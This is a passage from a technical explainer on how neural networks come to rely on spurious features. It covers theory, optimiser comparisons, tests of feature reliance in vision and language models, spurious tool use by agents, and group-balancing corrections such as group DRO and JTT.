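- In phase Ib, the weights on the third entry grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR rule grow at a similar relative rate, but the term that gets their growth started is smaller by a factor of about √d. At the end of this phase, the third entry decides the network's answer on almost every input.
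- Phase II takes up most of training. The network is now confident on the majority examples, so growth of the spurious weights slows down, and growth of the weights on the XOR rule almost stops. This is gradient starvation in a network whose kernel can change.

They prove that, by the end of phase II, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority groups and to 0 on the minority groups as the input dimension d grows. This takes about ln(d)/η steps, where η is the step size. Margalit Glasgow had earlier shown that a network can learn XOR in about that many steps when there is no spurious feature. Because the limit is in the input dimension rather than training time, the theorem doesn't show that the network would still fail with longer training.

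The theorem also requires the minority share, 1 − q, to shrink faster than 1/ln d as the input size d grows. As the calculation with 100 photographs shows, the spurious feature stops growing when its contribution reaches ln(q/(1 − q)), but the proof requires it to grow until its contribution is about ln ln d. If the minority share were fixed, the growth would stop too early for a large enough d. Phase I doesn't require this condition, so the spurious feature still takes the lead when the minority share is constant.

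### Whether the core feature catches up

For a constant minority share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer what they call preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough minority share, the weights on the third entry rose, overshot and fell. Around step 500, several hidden units learned the XOR rule. The network eventually classified both majority and minority examples correctly, though some units still responded to the third entry.

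They also solved a simplified model of a single hidden unit. Writing γ for ln(q/(1 − q)), the core weight grows exponentially at the rate 2q(1 − q)γ, and overtakes the spurious weight √γ after a time of

ln(√γ/w₀) / (2q(1 − q)γ),

where w₀ is the core weight when the spurious feature stops growing and time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. If w₀ is 0.01, the core feature overtakes at time 13 with a minority share of 10%, at time 59 with a share of 1%, and at time 404 with a share of 0.1%. So making the minority ten times rarer delays the core feature by a factor of between four and seven. The model ignores the core weight's own effect on the errors, and LaBonte and Muthukumar leave the full analysis open.

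Qiu and colleagues had studied the same question experimentally, with more complicated features. Some were parities, which are products of several input entries that are each +1 or −1. A network has to discover all the entries of a parity together, so longer parities are much harder to learn. Others were staircases, which depend on the sign of a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A network can learn a staircase one term at a time, which Qiu and colleagues consider closer to learning from real data.

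The network learned the spurious feature first and the core feature much later when the majority share was 0.9, the core feature was a parity of ten entries and the spurious feature was a parity of four. It learned both at the same time when the features were staircases of fourteen and seven entries. The second result is a problem for correction methods that find minority examples by assuming the network learns the spurious feature first.

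Qiu and colleagues also found that a simpler spurious feature delayed learning of the core feature more, although even one nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay. Raising the majority share made little difference up to a threshold, after which training took far longer. One reason, according to their formulas for parities, is that the initial gradient towards the spurious feature is proportional to 2q − 1, so it exceeds the gradient towards the core feature only when q is large enough. This condition has the same form as Fazla and Hashemi's but uses a different measure of strength.

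Even with a majority share of 0.99, the networks in these experiments eventually fitted the core feature perfectly. This is compatible with the XOR theorem, which covers only a limited training time and a vanishing minority. Both studies also supplied new examples at every step. On a fixed dataset, a large network can memorise its few minority examples, as the small linear model did with the scratch on the photograph. The loss on those examples then also disappears, which removes most of the remaining pressure to learn the core feature. Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse results when the dataset was limited.

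Learning the core feature didn't remove the spurious one. Separate groups of hidden units handled the two features. When the majority share was high, the units for the spurious feature kept their weights through long training, even with regularisation, but these weights faded when the share was about 0.6.

The loss function explains some of this. Suppose the core feature contributes γ_c to the score and the spurious feature γ_s. The average loss is then

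−q ln φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − q) ln φ(γ_c − γ_s),

where φ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). With q at 0.9, the best value of γ_s is 2.2 when γ_c is zero. As γ_c grows, the best value of γ_s falls towards 1.1, half of ln(q/(1 − q)), and goes no lower. (Qiu and colleagues write that it tends to zero, but setting the slope of this formula to zero gives the larger value.) A spurious contribution of 1.1 does no harm on a clear photograph of a duck, where γ_c is much larger. It could still change the answer when the bird is blurred or partly hidden.

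### How the amount of data changes the preferred feature

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* asks which feature a network ends up using when it trains fully on a dataset of fixed size. The paper, by Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, treats learning as data compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N photographs that they already have. You could first send a model that predicts the labels, and then the corrections it needs. The model costs L bits, and each label costs D bits more than it would with a perfect model of the label probabilities. The total to minimise is

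L + N·D.

A simple model has a small L, which matters most when there are few examples. An accurate model has a small D, which matters most when there are many. Two models cost the same when L₁ + N·D₁ = L₂ + N·D₂, and solving for N gives the size of dataset at which the preference switches:

N = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂).

In an invented case, three models classify X-rays from several hospitals. The spurious model uses a crude feature such as overall brightness, and takes 100 bits plus 0.25 bits per example. The robust model uses the lungs, and takes 2,100 bits plus 0.05 bits per example. The environment-reading model also identifies which hospital each image came from and adjusts its answer to that hospital's rate of disease. It takes 22,100 bits plus 0.01 bits per example.

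The robust model overtakes the spurious one at 2,000/0.20 = 10,000 examples, and the environment-reading model overtakes the robust one at 20,000/0.04 = 500,000.

| Number of examples | Spurious model | Robust model | Environment-reading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 350 bits | 2,150 bits | 22,110 bits |
| 100,000 | 25,100 bits | 7,100 bits | 23,100 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 250,100 bits | 52,100 bits | 32,100 bits |

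So more data helps up to a point, but can then do harm. The environment-reading model is the most accurate at the training hospitals, but its adjustments may be wrong at a new one. Its advantage also depends on the training hospitals differing in ways worth learning.

To test the account, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour was a simple spurious feature, and a watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from a different set of patterns in each environment, was a complex one. They trained new networks on datasets of different sizes and used the same kind of shuffling test as Shah and colleagues to find which feature each network relied on most.

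As the dataset grew, the networks switched from using colour to using the digit in one scenario, and from the digit to the watermark in the other. Adding noise to the colour made the first switch happen earlier, and increasing the number of watermark patterns delayed the second. Across all settings, the predicted dataset sizes at the switch were close to the observed ones, with a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts an abrupt change, but real networks changed gradually and used both features near the switch.

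To estimate L, the researchers trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss on new examples before the network had learned it. A feature therefore counts as "simple" in this test if a network can learn it from few examples. The theory uses the results for separate features to predict what happens when they compete, but it doesn't explain why networks need fewer examples to learn a colour than a shape. It also assumes that the candidate models use entirely different features, which is rarely true outside artificial datasets.

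### Whether a different optimiser helps

Plain gradient descent makes larger changes to parameters with larger gradients, so strong features grow faster. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, which evens out the steps. On Adam's first step, every parameter moves by the same amount.

To see the effect, we train the linear model on the lake duck alone until its output is 1, then test it on the duck in a wood. The middle column shows the results for gradient descent, and the last column for a simplified version of Adam, which moves both weights equally at every step.

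| Size of the background signal (bird signal = 1) | Gradient descent | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.88 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The right answer is positive. Equal steps reduce the error when the background is the stronger signal, but make a correct answer less confident when the background is the weaker signal.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found a benefit from Adam in several tests. They first considered a problem in which one label has two clusters of points and the other has one, so the best boundary is bent. They proved that a two-layer network learns a straight boundary using one coordinate when trained by gradient descent, but a bent boundary using both coordinates when trained by the equal-step method. The proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified loss.

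They then trained networks to distinguish handwritten 0s with a red patch from 1s and 2s with a green patch, and swapped the colours in the test images. The network trained with Adam got 86% right, and the one trained with SGD got 66.6%. Adam also did better on the smallest groups in four standard datasets, including Waterbirds.

Accuracy sometimes stayed low despite the improvement. On Shah and colleagues' images of digits joined to vehicles, where the digit now matched the label 95% of the time, Adam raised accuracy on the worst group from 0.8% to 14.2%. Retraining only the final layer on balanced groups raised it to 84.7% for Adam and 71.0% for SGD, so both networks had learned much more about the vehicles than their original final layers used.

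Muon, a newer optimiser, evens out the steps more than Adam does. It treats the update to each layer as a matrix, separates the matrix into independent directions, and makes the update equally large in all of them. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared Muon with SGD in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. In two-layer linear networks, gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, starting with the strongest. A simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed, so it finishes learning the weakest first.

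Dragutinović and colleagues dispute the earlier claim that SGD's preference for simple solutions makes it worse than Adam or Muon when the data contain spurious features. They added one bright pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position indicated which digit it was. The network trained with SGD relied on the handwriting alone for longer than the one trained with Muon, and reached a higher peak accuracy on digits without the pixel. When the pixel indicated the wrong digit, the SGD network more often followed the handwriting, while the Muon network more often followed the pixel. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage and Muon came to perform better.

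This is the same reversal as in the linear example. SGD favours the stronger feature, which helps if that is the core feature, while optimisers that even out the steps help if the stronger feature is spurious. The two studies can both be right, because Vasudeva and colleagues mostly used spurious features that were easy for SGD to learn. Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment with the two bands shows that Adam doesn't always help, even when one feature is dominant. Comparing peak accuracies also overstates how well an optimiser does if its network later starts to use the pixel, because an engineer would need test images without the pixel to stop training at the peak.

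Dragutinović and colleagues found another disadvantage of learning everything at once. They trained a small linear network to translate four numbers from seven input formats into seven output formats, but paired each input format with only two output formats. With SGD, the network learned a representation that all the formats shared, so it was also correct on combinations it had not trained on. With the simplified Muon, it fitted the training combinations just as well but failed on most of the others.

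## Testing which features a trained model relies on

The researchers who compared optimisers had added the coloured patches and bright pixels themselves, so they knew which features to test for. Someone who has trained a model on ordinary photographs or text has no such list. She also needs a way to measure reliance, which is how far the model's output changes with a feature when the other features stay fixed. For a feature a with two values, 0 and 1, let z stand for everything else in the input. The average reliance on a is then

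R(a) = average over z of |f(a = 1, z) − f(a = 0, z)|.

The linear model trained on the lake duck alone computes (16s + c)/17. Changing the background s moves its output by 32/17, or about 1.88, and changing the bird c moves it by 2/17, or about 0.12. (The shortcut bias that Hermann and colleagues measured also subtracts the optimal classifier's reliance, so it requires knowing how the data arose.)

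Researchers can only approximate this measure, because nobody can change one feature of a real photograph or sentence and keep everything else exactly the same. In a conflict test, they show the model a photograph of a duck in a wood and record whether its answer matches the bird or the background. In a removal test, they blank out the background and record how far accuracy falls. In an editing test, they change the background, check that the correct label hasn't changed, and compare the model's outputs before and after.

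### Decodable features that have no effect

A feature is decodable if someone can read it off the model's internal activations. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations to predict the feature. In the linear model, the bird contributes c/17 to the sum. A probe on that term would identify the bird every time, even though the bird never changes the sign of the output.

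The same thing happens in large networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, a type of image network, that had learned to count objects. It tested which activations affected the answer by patching, which means copying activations from one image's computation into another's. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations for the objects, but patching those activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, patching them did, although probes recovered little about the count. So a successful probe shows only that the information is available at that point, and an unsuccessful one doesn't show that the network isn't using the activations, because later layers may process them in ways that a simple probe cannot.

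*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found a similar gap in a language model that had to infer how expert its conversation partner was. Probes decoded the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but altering the activations there had no effect, and the same alteration only began to have an effect near layer 36. The study tested one model on variations of 28 conversations that the model had generated itself. A similar gap exists in the human visual system. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of that system, but only some of those parts predict how people will categorise the object.

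One way to test whether a model relies on a property is to remove it from the model's internal representations and measure how the predictions change. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with properties such as parts of speech in BERT, a language model, and measured the effect on its predictions of missing words. How well a probe could read a property from the representations was not correlated with how much removing it affected those predictions.

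### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known conflict test concerns texture and shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested four convolutional networks (CNNs) trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. They took 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, all of which the networks classified correctly. A program then redrew each object in the texture of something else, such as a cat with elephant skin, producing 1,280 conflict pictures in 16 categories. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 icons.

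| | Answers that matched the shape | Answers that matched the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages leave out answers that matched neither category, and many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. Still, the difference between the two is very large. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that this difference depended on the training data. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. This network followed the shape 81% of the time.

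A network that follows texture may still represent shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) trained probes on AlexNet's convolutional layers, and the probes identified the shape in 77.9% of conflict pictures and the texture in 65.6%. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) found that networks learn most of what they encode about shape in the first few passes through the data, and that this information is mostly in the last few layers. The conflict test therefore shows which feature had more influence on the answer in these pictures, but not what the networks can represent or how much they need texture in an ordinary photograph.

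### The dispute over texture bias

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the test was unfair to both the networks and the people. The texture pictures also contained colour and pieces of outline, so an answer that matched the "texture" could have been based on either of those instead. The program painted texture over the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture to use. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

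An earlier experiment supports the objection about the background. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) replaced the backgrounds of the conflict pictures with white, then gradually restored them. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background returned. It also rose with the size of the object, since an object's textured area grows with the square of its width, while its outline grows only in proportion to its width.

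Burgert and colleagues instead measured how accuracy changed when they suppressed particular features. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt its overall shape, or into a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape too. To suppress texture, they smoothed fine detail with a filter that preserves edges, and to suppress colour, they turned the picture grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified altered versions of 800 pictures. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but the second was trained with a modern recipe.

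| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They concluded that CNNs have no inherent bias towards texture and rely mainly on local shape, though better training reduces this.

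Conflict tests and removal tests can give different results for the same network. Let S be +1 for a cat's shape and −1 for an elephant's, let T be the same for texture, and suppose the network classifies a picture as a cat when S + 1.5T is positive. A cat with elephant skin scores −0.5, so the network follows texture in every conflict picture. An ordinary cat scores 2.5. Removing its texture (setting T to 0) lowers the score to 1, and removing its shape lowers it to 1.5. Both scores are still positive, so the network loses no accuracy in either removal test. The conflict test compares the weights of the two features, while the removal test checks whether the remaining features are enough. A small loss of accuracy after removal therefore doesn't show that the network didn't use the feature.

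The conflict test can also mislead when the texture signal is too strong. Suppose another network uses 1.5S + T, which gives shape more weight than texture. It scores a cat with elephant skin at 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and answers "cat". But if the elephant texture also covers the background and counts double, the score is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and the network answers "elephant".

The removal test also has a problem, because it didn't remove the features equally. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each feature survived, on a scale where the original picture is 1. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left 0.18 of the shape, while a filter with almost the same settings as the one in the experiment left 0.52 of the texture. So the comparison between 28% and 80% for ResNet-50 is between removing most of the shape and removing only about half of the texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, and a network may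 fail on shuffled pictures because they are unlike anything in its training data. Better evidence for Burgert and colleagues' view is that networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

Part of the disagreement is about how to define texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape, so some of what they called texture would be local shape for Burgert and colleagues. Both studies found that the basic ResNet-50 depends heavily on small-scale patterns, and that training it differently changes this.

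Removal tests have the advantage of working on images without obvious object shapes. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, it generally relied more on colour, while on aerial and satellite images it relied more on texture. The features an architecture relies on seem to vary with the kind of image, so a single test probably can't identify them for every kind.

### Word overlap and sentence templates

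Similar suspicions led researchers to build conflict tests for text. In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether one sentence implies another. It can often get this right by checking whether the two share most of their words. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built HANS, a test set in which that rule fails half the time. For example, "The dog chased the cat" shares every word with "The cat chased the dog" but doesn't imply it.

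*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) trained BERT on MNLI, a standard inference dataset. BERT then scored about 52% on HANS, where answering "implied" every time would score 50%. RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, scored 74%. BERT's low score shows that it mostly follows word overlap when overlap and meaning disagree. RoBERTa may still use overlap to some extent, despite its higher score.

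In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested a less visible cue, the syntactic template, which is a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. If geography questions usually follow one template, a model might learn to give geographical answers to anything with that template. In their illustration, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same template as "Where is Paris located?" and got the same answer, "France".

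To control the cue, they built a dataset of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia. Each example links two entities through a relation, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. There were 17 relations, which the researchers treated as separate subject areas, and each had its own template. The wording was deliberately vague, so that every sentence meant roughly "X is related to Y". They then fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open language models, to complete the sentences, and tested it with five variants of each template. The in-domain tests used the template that belonged to the relation, and the cross-domain tests used one from another relation. These are the results for OLMo-2-13B-Instruct, with the wording for the "country" relation:

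| Variant | Words between the two entities | In-domain accuracy | Cross-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | random words in the same grammatical pattern | 0.13 | 0.24 |
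| Paraphrase | the same meaning in a different sentence structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The entities were the same in both columns, so the fall from 0.94 to 0.40 shows that the template had a large effect on the answer. Larger models were no less affected. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, fell from 0.93 to 0.42, and the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.92 to 0.51. Versions without instruction training gave similar results.

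It is less clear that the model made a mistake. When the researchers put Catalonia into the template for "what kind of thing is this?", the model output "province" instead of "Spain". The wording was so vague that the template was the main sign of which relation the sentence was about, so it was sensible to use it. The experiment is good evidence that the model relies on syntax, but whether that reliance is spurious depends on what the designer wanted the sentences to mean.

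Shaib and colleagues also took the high antonym score as evidence that syntax can override meaning. But to "lack" a "detachment" is to have a connection, so at least this antonym sentence doesn't reverse the original. The disfluent sentences did destroy the meaning while preserving the grammar, and the model mostly failed on them.

Memorised pairs, such as Paris and France, cannot fully explain the fine-tuned models' answers. Shaib and colleagues argue that a model relying only on such pairs would do well with every template, but the fine-tuned models do much worse with templates from other subject areas.

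### Models already in use

To test models they had not fine-tuned, Shaib and colleagues used templates from FlanV2, a collection of instructions that developers use in training. They couldn't tell which templates had been paired with which examples in each model's training, so they called a template in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and cross-domain if it didn't. The table gives accuracy on the synonym variant for judging the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140) and for natural language inference (E-SNLI).

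| Model | Sentiment140, in-domain | Sentiment140, cross-domain | E-SNLI, in-domain | E-SNLI, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Shaib and colleagues take Llama's stable results on E-SNLI as a sign of memorisation. The model might also have worked out the task from the two sentences and the answer options, whatever the instruction looked like.

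The drops in the other models are weaker evidence than those in the fine-tuned ones, because the way of sorting templates would tend to produce a drop anyway. Suppose a model is sensitive to wording but has no association between syntax and subject area. The sorting puts templates that happen to work in the in-domain group and templates that happen to fail in the cross-domain group. Their synonym versions are nearly the same, so they will usually get the same results, and the model will do worse on the cross-domain group. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama speculative, since only OLMo is known to have trained on these datasets. They did not test reasoning models.

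### Finding cues automatically

All these tests need someone to suspect a feature first. Ravuru and Srivastava tried to automate that step as well. Their system, UNMASK, works on text classifiers as follows:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any input, such as whether the hypothesis contains "not", "never" or another negation word.
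2. The system repairs faulty code, merges duplicates, and keeps patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. On MNLI, this reduced 625 candidates to 10.
3. It checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label more often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern and keep the meaning, for instance by changing "the office was not open" to "the office was closed". The code from the first step confirms that the pattern has gone, and a different language model checks the meaning.
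5. The system compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. The pattern counts as used if the average fall is more than 3 percentage points and statistically significant.

By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten MNLI patterns and RoBERTa used six. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of "implied" by 11 to 15 points, depending on how the pattern defined overlap. RoBERTa also relied on overlap, despite its better score on HANS. Removing negation words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points. Three rarer patterns for contradiction affected BERT but had no clear effect on RoBERTa, although both models had the same training data. A correlation in the data therefore does not show that a particular model uses it.

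Ravuru and Srivastava make the same argument from a pattern that failed on both models, in which the premise contains a word like "always" and the hypothesis one like "never". It had the strongest correlation of all, with the odds of a contradiction ten times higher when it is present. But removing it lowered the probability of "contradiction" by an average of 7.4 points, a larger drop than for one of the patterns that passed on BERT. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so it more likely failed because there were too few edited examples to establish an effect.

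On film reviews, the system found ten patterns for each of two datasets, mostly lists of words such as "excellent" or "stupid". It could test thirteen of them, and BERT used none, since the edits changed the average probabilities by less than 1 point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the model is meant to identify. But an edit that removes "excellent" and keeps the review favourable has to replace it with other favourable wording. The result therefore shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, but not how much it depends on favourable words in general.

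Positive results also need careful interpretation. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the right label, so a few changed the meaning. When an example contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. In the system's other main test, on a classifier of toxic comments, removing religious words lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 percentage points, but some of these edits could have removed insults as well. The patterns the classifier used also included derogatory words such as "idiot", which are a reasonable sign of toxicity. An editing test can establish that a classifier uses a feature, but people have to decide whether it should. UNMASK also misses anything that a line of code cannot detect, such as a writer's general style.

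### Agents that search when they see a tag

A model can rely on a spurious feature in an intermediate step and still give the right answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in a 7-billion-parameter language model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, where search helps, and 500 maths problems, where code helps. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each training run, they added an irrelevant cue, such as a line that looked like a web index's source label, to all questions of one kind.

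They then gave the model the same maths problems with and without the cue, which comes close to changing one feature and holding the rest fixed. The model trained with the web-index cue searched on 40.1% of simple problems when the cue was present and 0.9% when it was absent, a difference of 39.2 points. On harder problems the difference was 19.9 points. For a model trained without cues, the difference on simple problems was less than 2 points, so the cue alone did not cause the searches.

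Accuracy on the simple problems was 83.0% with the cue and 84.4% without it, so someone who checked only the answers would hardly have noticed a difference. Accuracy fell more with another cue, an instruction to put the answer between a pair of tags.

Cues that suggested programming had much less effect. When Yang and colleagues added one to the maths problems in training, the model made few extra calls to Python on factual questions. They attribute this to a lack of competence, because the model had not learned to use Python reliably enough to associate that use with a cue. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on the maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. To separate competence from the cue's meaning, they swapped the cues. Programming cues on factual questions increased searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points, and search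 cues on maths problems had no clear effect on Python use. The strong effect therefore appeared only when the model had learned the task and the cue also suggested the tool.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one model, two tasks and a single run per condition. The negative results don't show that programming cues are harmless, since longer training might have taught the model to use Python well. The effect of the correlation's strength is uncertain for the same reason. With the answer-tag cue on harder problems, needless searches rose by 21.7 points when every example with the cue was a factual question, by 11.7 points when 80% were, and not at all when 70% were. Yang and colleagues suggest there is a threshold but don't know whether it holds for other cues or longer training.

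They also subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. The unwanted searches on maths problems then fell to nearly zero, with or without the cue, but the model may have learned only that it should not search on maths problems. Finding out whether the cue still influenced it would require testing it on other questions where search is optional.

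## Correcting feature use by balancing groups and retraining

When a model relies on a spurious feature, the most widely studied corrections change how much each training example counts, so that the feature no longer helps to predict the label. This requires knowing or guessing which examples go against the correlation.

### Four groups of birds

A group is the set of examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature, and worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds to study it. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, using oceans and lakes for water and two kinds of forest for land. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird have the matching background:

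| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95%. It misclassifies every image in the two minority groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and MNLI, the inference dataset. In CelebA, the label was hair colour, the spurious feature was gender, and the smallest group was blond men, who made up 1,387 of the 162,770 images. In MNLI, the spurious feature was the presence of a negation word such as "never", which often appears in examples labelled as contradictions.

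### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g, the aim is to find the parameters θ that minimise

max_g L_g(θ).

Each group has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. Training repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random, pick an example from it, and compute the loss ℓ on that example.
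2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight.

Groups with high losses therefore gain influence. An earlier version gave all the influence to the group with the highest current loss, which made training less stable.

In the earlier loss formula for two competing features, the worst group's loss is smallest when the spurious feature's contribution γ_s is 0, for any fixed contribution from the core feature. With ERM and a majority share of 95%, the γ_s that minimises average loss is always at least 1.47.

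Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. It also assumes that the engineer has chosen the right groups and has some examples of each. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that samples every group equally often. These are the worst-group accuracies on test data:

| | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
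| MNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

The gain came with a drop in average accuracy, from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds. Equal sampling did nearly as well on the images but failed on MNLI, where the network seemed to fit the rarest group at the expense of the others. Groups differ in difficulty, so weighting them equally may not equalise their losses. Sagawa and colleagues also constructed a case where no fixed set of weights leads to the group DRO solution. Such a case requires a loss function with several separate low points, which networks generally have.

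### Why weights can stop mattering

Those results depended on stopping the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to nearly 100% accuracy on every group, group DRO and ERM both scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group, and their scores on MNLI differed by less than a point. They describe the two methods as performing similarly on all three datasets, although group DRO scored 76.9% on Waterbirds and ERM scored 60.0%.

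A network that fits every example has almost no loss in any group, so it already minimises both the average loss and the worst group's loss. Suppose the linear model with inputs 4s for the background and c for the bird is trained on 19 photographs of ducks on a lake and one of a duck in a wood, all with target +1. Each photograph has its own scratch, which the model receives as an extra input of 4. After training from zero weights to an exact fit, the model gives a new duck in a wood, without a scratch, a score of −0.44.

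Giving the photograph of the duck in a wood 19 times as much weight in training leaves that score at −0.44. Gradient descent only adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, and only one combination of those inputs fits all 20 photographs. The extra weight changes how quickly training reaches that combination.

Shiori Sagawa, Aditi Raghunathan, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang found in 2020 that making a model larger than it needs to be to fit the training data could improve average accuracy but reduce accuracy on minority groups, even when training gave those groups extra weight. They attributed this to the model's bias towards memorising as few examples as possible. A model that uses the background has to memorise only the few examples where the background is misleading.

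Their remedy was subsampling, which discards majority examples until the groups are equal in size. In the linear model, keeping one lake duck and one duck in a wood, each with its scratch, raises the new duck's score to 0.11, which has the right sign. Relying on the background would now leave half the examples as exceptions. The disadvantage is the loss of data. Subsampling Waterbirds to 56 images per group keeps only 224 of its 4,795 images.

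The other remedy is regularisation, which here means either a strong penalty on large parameters or stopping training early. After one small step from zero, or under a very strong penalty, each feature's parameter in the linear model is proportional to that feature's total over the training examples. Without weighting, the totals are 72 for the background and 20 for the bird, so the model's output for the new duck has the wrong sign. Counting the exception 19 times makes the background's total zero, which corrects the sign.

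Sagawa and colleagues found this in real networks too. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to a perfect fit | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped after one pass | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation made ERM worse. When a network can't fit every example, ERM leaves the minority examples poorly fitted because they hardly affect the average loss. The penalty on Waterbirds was 10,000 times the usual one. On MNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help, but early stopping did.

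Models still generalised less well on small groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### Just Train Twice

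Many datasets have no group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Evan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, infers the minority examples from a network's mistakes:

1. Train a network by ERM for a few passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network from scratch, counting each of those examples λ times.

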